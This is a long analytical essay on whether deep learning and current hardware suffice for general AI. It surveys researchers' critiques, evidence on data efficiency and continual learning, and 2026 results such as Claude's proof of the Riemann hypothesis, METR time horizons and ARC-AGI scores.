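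Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a small company could pick the next such idea out of fifty. Sutskever answered that his company's $3 billion goes further than it seems, because its rivals spend much of their compute on serving customers. That helps with moderately large tests but not with an idea whose advantage appears only at the largest scale, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues had warned about.

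### Sutton and LeCun: the wrong thing to learn

Rich Sutton objects to what LLMs learn from. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen if it acts. An unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the model's weights. He also thinks that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world, and that without a goal the system has no standard for correcting itself. He wants machines to learn as animals do, by trying things and seeing what works. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

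Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with an LLM and then let it learn from experience, as they already do when they reward models for solving maths problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a step without observing the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not do harm in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start there get stuck with that approach, and people with more scalable methods overtake them. He is generalising from history, and LLMs might be an exception.

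Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he called LLMs an amazing breakthrough but said fluent language was only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Javed, who was more conciliatory, said developers could do as much initial training as they liked, and that the big disagreement was about letting models keep learning afterwards. He was willing to apply Oak Lab's methods to a new foundation model if it was trained with them from the start.

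Those methods are deep learning, or at least close to it. The "continual backprop" algorithm adjusts weights by the usual gradient method but keeps adding units with random weights, so the network always has new units to learn with. Sutton therefore objects to LLMs and fixed weights, and his view too is compatible with deep learning being sufficient.

Sutton is much more definite than Sutskever about hardware. He thinks general intelligence is within reach partly because "our computers are so fast". Oak Lab's target is a network with a trillion weights that learns continuously on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current memory. They expect it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, or improves about 100 times in ten years, so the same network should need 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already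 use less power than that.

With existing chips, 2,000 watts looks optimistic. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fill the memory of about thirteen H100s, which together draw around 9,000 watts. That is still very little for a data centre. If Sutton and Javed are right about the algorithm, existing hardware is easily enough, and how quickly hardware improves, which is uncertain, affects only how small the machine could become.

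Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also wants to keep neural networks and gradient descent. He thinks it is a mistake to train a model to predict every detail of what comes next. In a video of a car on a tree-lined street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. He would instead train the network to predict an abstract summary of the next scene, which could include the car's path and leave out the leaves.

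LeCun has also argued that errors build up as an LLM writes, because any token can take an answer permanently off course. This is the same arithmetic of many-step tasks that janus used to argue for scaling. LeCun's argument is weak against today's models, because they can often correct their own mistakes.

LeCun is not among those who say the hardware is enough. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that computers were still far from matching the brain's computing power and might take a couple of decades to get there. If AGI needs as much computation as the brain, his estimate implies that researchers lack sufficient hardware as well as a suitable method.

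### Marcus and Chollet: symbols and search

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to work with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables. One of his oldest examples is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it copies the other digits but puts a 0 at the end, because its training never required a 1 there. A program with the rule "output x" would copy any number, because x can stand for anything.

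Today's LLMs copy odd numbers easily because their training data included every sort of number. Marcus claims more broadly that networks become unreliable when a problem differs enough from their training data, and that more data only moves the point at which this happens. In 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 had vindicated him because it did better when it could write and run code. A supporter of deep learning could describe the same system as a deep network that uses a tool, so the dispute is partly about what to call a hybrid.

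François Chollet gives symbolic programs an even larger role. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. He favours searching for a short program that carries out the rule, with a deep network to guide the search. If the program has ten steps and each step can be any of 50 operations, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, programs to try. If the network narrows each step to five likely operations, 5¹⁰, or about ten million, remain.

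Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how far search can get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. That is about as good as the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than 1/5,000 of the cost, though the contest used different, private puzzles. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the previous year's winning neural network, the combined system scored 31.5% in the contest. They conclude that the combination beats either method alone, and they don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

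This is good evidence that a different method can solve some reasoning puzzles with very little compute. But AlexNot failed on most of the puzzles it was given, and solving grid puzzles is a small part of what people can do. So the result gives little idea of how much compute a general system of this kind would need.

Neither Marcus's nor Chollet's case depends on hardware being sufficient. Marcus's argument is about what networks can represent, and he gives no figure for the compute a hybrid would need. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, and its formula leaves out the amount of computing used. His best-known complaint, which Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeats in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, is that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. This implies that other research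 would have got further, but not that it could have reached AGI on existing machines.

| Critic | Keeps neural networks? | Keeps gradient descent? | Keeps LLMs? | Says the hardware is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Expects a very different algorithm | Expects a very different algorithm | No | Yes, probably one gaming PC |
| lsusr | Perhaps for processing inputs | Perhaps for processing inputs | No | Probably |
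| Cannell | Yes | Not clear | Not clear | Yes, about 1,000 graphics cards |
| Sutskever | Yes | Apparently | Not in their present form | Enough to test ideas, unsure about AGI |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes, with new random units | Not as the main route | Yes, with the right algorithm |
| LeCun | Yes | Yes | No | No, as of 2024 |
| Marcus | As one part | As one part | As one part at most | No clear position |
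| Chollet | To guide a search | To train the guide | Not as the main route | No clear position |

Only Byrnes and lsusr clearly say that the hardware is enough and that the core of AGI will be something other than deep learning. Sutton is just as confident about hardware, but the algorithm he is looking for would probably count as deep learning.

### Would someone already have found it?

Byrnes considers an objection he associates with Paul Christiano: if a far better algorithm could run on existing hardware, whoever found it could make a fortune, so it seems odd that nobody has found one. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely appear many years after they first became possible, but he gives some exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. His more serious example is causal inference, which confused researchers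 for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple way to think about it.

Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had found a proof despite a million-dollar prize, and he guessed that this was just because it was hard. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude have now proved it. The proof supports Byrnes's point that people can fail to find a solution for well over a century even though one exists. But he also used the example to suggest that an answer can be elegant and still take a long time to find, and this proof is not obviously elegant. The first version had 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, which Claude has since cut to 76,000. The LLM's large role in the proof is also awkward for Byrnes, because he expects LLMs to be no more than useful tools in the search for a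 new kind of AI.

Cannell agrees that knowledge is the main obstacle, but he gives a reason to take the objection seriously. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that programmers soon discover most of what each generation of hardware can do. No programmer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console. But games programmers can see at once whether a change has made the picture better or faster, while someone working on the brain's algorithm may see nothing impressive until most of its parts are in place.

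The objection is harder to answer for people who think less compute is needed. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer ran at nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005. If Byrnes is right that 10¹⁴ is enough, the best-equipped laboratories have had fast enough machines for two decades. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, no supercomputer was clearly fast enough until about 2018, and the failure to find the algorithm is much less surprising. Byrnes can answer that hardly anyone used supercomputers to test new learning algorithms, and that ordinary researchers got comparable speed on their desks only around 2022.

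Few people are looking for new methods. Sutskever says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so that there are now more companies than ideas. Javed says he can't find any research group that even believes much greater efficiency is possible. He adds that a new approach would almost certainly do worse than LLMs at first, which a company with products to sell can't accept. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale.

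These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from people who want their alternatives taken seriously. They also explain the years since 2020 better than the decades of varied research before then. The cortex is still the best reply to the objection, because the brain's algorithm certainly exists even though nobody has found it. The objection is stronger against the further claim that this algorithm would need little computing power to run on a chip.

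### Surveys of researchers

In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly academics, how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People sometimes report this as three quarters of experts thinking that LLMs won't lead to AGI.

In the question, "current AI approaches" could include deep networks other than LLMs, but "scaling up" leaves out new ideas. Sutskever could therefore answer "very unlikely" and still have complete faith in deep learning. So could Holden Karnofsky, who doubted that the exact GPT design would be enough but thought something similar might be. The question also didn't mention hardware, so a respondent might have answered "unlikely" because they thought a good algorithm was missing or because they thought the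 necessary computers would never be affordable.

The result is therefore good evidence that many researchers in early 2025 thought AGI needed new ideas, but it doesn't show how many rejected the claim that deep learning is enough or accepted the claim that the hardware is. The respondents also chose to take part, and more than a year of rapid progress has followed since they answered.

Researchers can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect AGI within a few decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The two surveys had different respondents, but their results are compatible if researchers expect someone to find the missing ideas.

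People who work on AI safety and governance seem to hold a very different opinion. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of them see LLMs as on a continuous path to superintelligence. He adds that many will say, if asked directly, that of course AI methods might change in important ways before then, but that they answer every other question about the future of AI as if they expected no such change.

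## Do heavy data needs and weak continual learning show that an algorithm is missing?

LLMs train on far more words than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime, and their weights normally stop changing once developers release them. People learn a language from a tiny fraction of that amount and keep learning into old age, so some algorithm can do both. This is the main empirical reason to think that the hardware might be enough even if deep learning is not. But it doesn't show that AGI needs a missing algorithm unless nothing else explains the difference and an AGI has to learn the way people do.

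### How big is the difference?

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. At that rate, she will have encountered 40 to 140 million by age 20. Developers of leading models rarely publish how much text they use, but FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, gives a sense of the scale. It holds 18.5 trillion tokens (*Repetition Mismatch*, 2026), or about 14 trillion words. That is 140,000 times the 100 million words a 20-year-old might have encountered.

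The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns more than any person does. Its text covers many languages and almost every subject. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever answers that a fifteen-year-old knows much less but knows it more deeply. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

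There is a similar gap in compute. On the figures Byrnes compares in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the ratio of training compute to the compute for a year's work afterwards is about seven orders of magnitude higher for AI than for a person. The figure for AI is Karnofsky's extrapolation, so this is weaker evidence than the word counts.

Byrnes also mentions an explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the brain is a very large network that dies before it can finish training. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ examples, which would take about six million years at ten per second. Early humans couldn't live that long, so their brains evolved to train on less. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than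 its number of synapses suggests, and that its algorithm may not follow the Chinchilla rule.

A brain may also learn more from each word by doing more computation. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years, or 6 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100 million words. If GPT-6 Astra trained on 14 trillion words, its 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP are about 7 × 10¹³ per word, roughly a ninetieth as much. The comparison is crude because brains use much of their computation for seeing and moving. Still, it suggests that deep networks might need less data if developers used more compute per word.

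### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Amodei accepts that this is a real puzzle. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. An LLM starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. If he is right, the number of words a child encounters leaves out what evolution built into her brain before birth.

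The genome limits how much evolution can have handed down. It has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to store a letter and 750 million bytes to store them all. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 billion bytes at two bytes each, about 470 times as much. The brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take up about 130,000 times as much as the genome, even at one byte each. Evolution therefore can't have handed down anything like a trained network's weights, especially as the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

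It could have passed on a good design, such as rules for learning, a rough wiring plan and a few basic drives. A short design can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. For example, a convolutional network uses the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately in each part of the image. A programmer can specify this in a few lines of code.

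If evolution's contribution was of this kind, it was a better learning algorithm, or at least a better starting point for one. The appeal to evolution then supports the view that current methods lack something. Amodei can still reply that pretraining makes up for the lack by brute force, and that developers need to do it only once.

### Do the senses make up for the missing words?

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Moravec said that eyes and ears take in megabytes every second. At just one megabyte per second, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day receives about 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes in twenty years. FineWeb contains about 7 × 10¹³ bytes of text. By this measure, the person has received five or six times as much data as the model.

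Much of that data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Sight also doesn't seem essential for learning language. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn it largely without difficulty, although sight may speed up the process. Blind children still hear tones of voice and handle objects, so the other senses may be important.

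Attempts to give small language models richer experience have been disappointing. The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Mueller and colleagues report that no 2024 entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) write in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the same was true in 2025, and that entries that learned by interacting with another model did no better than those trained on text alone. But few teams tried either approach, and captioned photographs capture little of what a child experiences.

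### Skills too recent for evolution

Sutskever's argument that people have a better way of learning rests on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have built in knowledge of them. More familiar examples, such as driving, are less convincing. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks that he himself could already recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. He had spent most of his life at home and had seen little variety, so much of this ability may come from evolution.

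Models are already better than the average person at mathematics and programming, as Patel pointed out, but being good at a subject is different from being good at learning. Earlier in the interview, Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models are like an extreme version of the first.

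The weak point of the argument is that a recent skill can depend on old abilities. Programmers use language, planning and memory for sequences, all of which evolution has had time to shape. So people may learn programming quickly because they have a good starting point that happens to be useful for many things, including some that evolution never selected for. This makes little difference to whether the hardware is sufficient, because a starting point that fits in the genome is small enough to put in a computer.

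### Fast learning inside a prompt

An LLM can already learn quickly from what is in its prompt. Amodei says models are very good at adapting within a context of a million tokens, which he compares to days or weeks of human reading. He thinks this may be enough for many jobs. A new employee might need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can read it all into its context and start work.

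Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a worker needs to know. He has tried using LLMs to pick the best clips from his interviews, and rates their work at about seven out of ten. A human editor gets better over months by learning Patel's tastes and his audience, but Patel has found no comparable way to help a model improve. He added that people report worse results when a context gets very long. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem that developers can solve by training models on them.

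Learning from prompts also seems to depend on a large amount of earlier training. Mueller and colleagues' small baseline models often did no better than chance when given worked examples in their prompts. Gul and colleagues still describe this ability as hard to produce in models of BabyLM size. Deep learning may therefore be able to produce a model that learns quickly, but so far only after long, slow training.

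### Can deep learning manage with less data?

Until recently, developers had little reason to make models learn from less data, because they could always collect more text. Deep networks may therefore be able to learn from less data than current models need.

The BabyLM Challenge tests this by having teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In one of its tests, models choose the grammatical sentence from two that are nearly identical. Warstadt and colleagues found that the 2023 winners outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. The winners used an improved transformer that learned by filling in hidden words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best 2025 entry in one of the 10-million-word rankings adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Many teams instead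 tried presenting easy material first, as parents do, but this rarely helped.

So a deep network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. The contest provides much less evidence about whether it can learn the rest of what a thirteen-year-old can do. For some tests, the organisers even let teams train the model further on the task itself.

In 2024, entries trained with more compute generally scored higher. The organisers now limit entries to about ten passes over the text, partly because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times. They have not limited compute, and Gul and colleagues cite estimates that the entries probably use no more compute than a child's brain does.

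Other researchers have tried using far more compute on a fixed amount of text, but with the usual training method the extra compute soon stops helping. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but further passes helped less and less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that with 200 million tokens, too many passes or too large a model made predictions worse, because the model was memorising its examples.

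They increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models together did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. Extending their curves to infinitely many, infinitely large models, they estimated that the limit would be equivalent to 5.17 times as much data. A single small model that learned from eight others kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.

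In a separate test, Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Together, eight models trained on the same 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems, while ordinary training on 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the gain came from better training settings, because the ordinary run used another team's settings. Using a smaller batch size and repeating the data raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

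Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, making up to 960 passes over 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, and used each copy as a teacher for the next. Then they combined the copies, giving more weight to the most useful ones. The combined copies matched a public reference method that had 12.9 times as much data. Eight ordinary models with 32 passes each had already been about 10 times as data-efficient as the reference method, so most of the gain didn't need the new techniques.

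| Experiment | Real text | What the extra compute was for | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 200 million tokens | Repeated passes and five large models | 3.75-fold |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 960 passes and many saved copies | 12.9-fold |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 200 million tokens | Rewritten versions of the text | 1.48-fold to 1.80-fold |

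The gains are relative to different baselines, so they are not strictly comparable. The last row comes from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), in which another language model rephrased each document or added explanations to it. This is weaker evidence for data efficiency because the rewriting model had itself trained on a vast amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work without such help, but they have not tested this by training a rewriting model from scratch.

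Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) are more pessimistic in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They extend the Chinchilla formula to

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η is how much one of those is worth compared with a fresh token. It falls as D′ grows, so extra passes eventually add almost nothing. By their fitted formula, unlimited repetition of 100 million tokens is worth at most about 30 extra copies of the text. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Chinchilla used, it is worth just over half a copy.

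The second figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million weights and was trained on at most 30 billion fresh tokens. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more data, but tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. If Qin and colleagues are right, repeating data will help little for companies that have already used most of the web, though it could still help a learner that starts with as few words as a child does.

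The best system of Mandal and colleagues answered only 49% of a standard set of easy school science questions, after seeing roughly as many words as a teenager has. Its training took about 10²¹ FLOP, around 1/600 of what a brain does in twenty years by Carlsmith's central estimate, so nobody has yet tried training a deep network on as few words as a child encounters with as much compute as a child's brain uses. A 13-fold improvement is also small next to a 140,000-fold gap, even if that gap is exaggerated. So far, the experiments show that deep learning can use data much more efficiently than it usually does, but not that it can match a person's efficiency.

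### Networks that lose the ability to learn

If developers simply kept training an LLM on new experience, it would tend to forget what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A deep network can also gradually become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers, even though the tasks had not become harder.

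In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton explains why networks stop learning. Training begins with random weights, which give the network a variety of units to build on, and long training uses up that variety. The study's remedy, continual backprop, gives new random weights to a few little-used units. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks, so in these experiments a small change to deep learning was enough to fix the problem.

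To prevent catastrophic forgetting, Sutton wants to give every weight its own learning rate and have the network learn those rates too. Most rates would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that matter for it. He called forgetting "totally curable", but he was describing work he hoped to do over the next couple of years. His co-founder Javed says the lack of continual learning is "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

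Some commercial models do learn from use. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool whose developers collect data from many users and update the shared model in one large batch. Updating in a batch preserves old knowledge better than updating on one example at a time, but a single user can't teach her own copy something specific. Javed contrasts this with people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

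In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to generate its own training text from a passage and then update its weights on that text. Its accuracy on questions about passages no longer in its input rose from about 33% to 47%. But its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it trained on new ones. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

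### Does an AGI have to learn like a person?

An algorithm that learns inefficiently could still produce an AGI if developers have enough data and computing power. Every surgeon has to go through medical school, but developers can train a model once and copy it. Divided among a million copies, GPT-6 Astra's training took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per copy, about a seven-hundredth of what a brain does in twenty years. This is one reason to agree with Amodei that the puzzle of sample efficiency probably doesn't matter. He thinks broad training and long prompts may be enough for his "country of geniuses", or at least a large part of it.

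Sutskever, by contrast, says that a human being is not an AGI, if that means someone who starts out able to do every job, because people know little and rely on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If the definition of AGI includes learning new work, a model that has a vast number of skills but can't learn more would not qualify.

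An algorithm can use data wastefully only where there is enough of it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute. Developers can make up some of the difference with reinforcement learning, since a program can generate and check any number of mathematics problems.

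They can also build simulations. Sequoia Capital's interviewer pointed out that several companies had trained self-driving cars mainly in simulated traffic. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build the simulations and correct them whenever the cars met something unexpected on real roads. He asked how anyone would produce the right artificial data for a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, before experts had worked out how such a drone should fly.

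There may never be a large dataset for work like that, for the habits of a particular company, or for the results of a new experiment. An LLM would have to learn from a few examples in its prompt, or its developers would have to find a way to update its weights without damaging what it has already learned. If neither works well enough, the missing algorithm matters for AGI as well as for efficiency, though it could still be a new way of training deep networks.

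## What does the record of deep learning up to late 2026 show?

Deep networks learn inefficiently and usually stop learning once developers release them. Yet in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for more than a century, though they still did badly at some tasks that depend on judgment. Whether this record supports the claim that deep learning is sufficient for general intelligence, given enough computing power, depends on what each result measures.

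### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Mathematicians had prized the problem partly because it seemed to need new ideas. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that a proof would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

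Alpöge guided the early part of the work. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he was trying to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he led Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he says. For example, Claude suggested how long a chain of operations the argument should use, a choice he expects to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline covers about six weeks, starting with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

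A result from August is better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic says the model found a new result about the Riemann zeta function while trying. According to TechSpot, 60 copies of Claude explored different approaches and checked the work, while people mostly told it to keep going. James Maynard of Oxford said the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to provide one. We can't infer from the two cases how much Alpöge's guidance added, because OpenAI's October result appeared between them.

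In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all 175,187 files of the proof, checked it with a second, independently written program, and found no error. Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true, but it will take them much longer to understand why, because even his 265-page guide for human readers takes thirteen steps of the argument for granted.

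### Hundreds of other problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months before its early December count, during the wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general theorems, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

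OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Almost all the results came from one AI agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation.

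They also report that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on about 9%. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost between about $1,000 and $11,000, which is still cheap for research mathematics. A mathematician can throw away the failures, but a surgeon or a company director can't. These results therefore show how good a model's best work is, but they are little evidence of how reliable it is.

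Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". This is recombination, and critics sometimes say that LLMs only recombine what is in their training data. But Sauer also mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that is true, recombination doesn't distinguish the models from people.

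### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on each task, most of them in software, and then has the models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR's usual analysis fits a curve of this form:

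p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on 27-hour tasks, 80% on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 20% on 108-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

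The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

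Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 models that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the recent gains, at lengths well above 30 minutes, can't be explained by that range being easy to cross.

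### Work without an answer key

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

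Companies' own measurements show a similar weakness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours for this work, well below 27 hours. The agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference (running trained models).

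*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the most emphasis on this difference. It compares the horizons at 80% success that benchmark scores would predict with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. For the same models, the predicted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents could reliably do only about 12 minutes' worth of real work. This may understate what AI can do, because real research includes tasks that nobody could complete, and because Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may have better models.

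A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only a year and a half behind the benchmarks, which would hardly matter for deep-learning sufficiency. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October. If this continues, it will be evidence that reinforcement learning teaches mainly what a program can check, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that.

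### Puzzles that are easy for people

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for most people, but each requires working out a new rule. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computation. The earlier GPT-4o had scored about 5%. On a harder version released in 2025, leading models initially scored in the low single digits, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. Chollet's team has since moved on to small video games whose rules the player has to discover.

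Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard AGI hasn't arrived, but such tasks are becoming harder to find. So far, none of his puzzles has shown a permanent limit to deep learning.

### Does a network with a proof checker count as deep learning?

Claude wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a language in which conventional software checks every step. Someone who shares Gary Marcus's view can call the proof a hybrid success, because the network proposes steps and a symbolic program with explicit rules rejects the bad ones, which is close to what he has long recommended. Without the checker, nobody could have trusted the proof's 17 million lines. Many other systems let a network search, run code or try thousands of approaches at once. Developers also use symbolic programs during training to decide which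 answers to reward.

Those who credit the network can reply that Lean had existed for more than a decade without proving anything comparable. Lean can reject false steps but can't suggest promising ones. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, so models can evidently find many proofs without fully translating them into Lean. Mathematicians also use proof checkers, and this isn't taken as evidence that they can't do mathematics.

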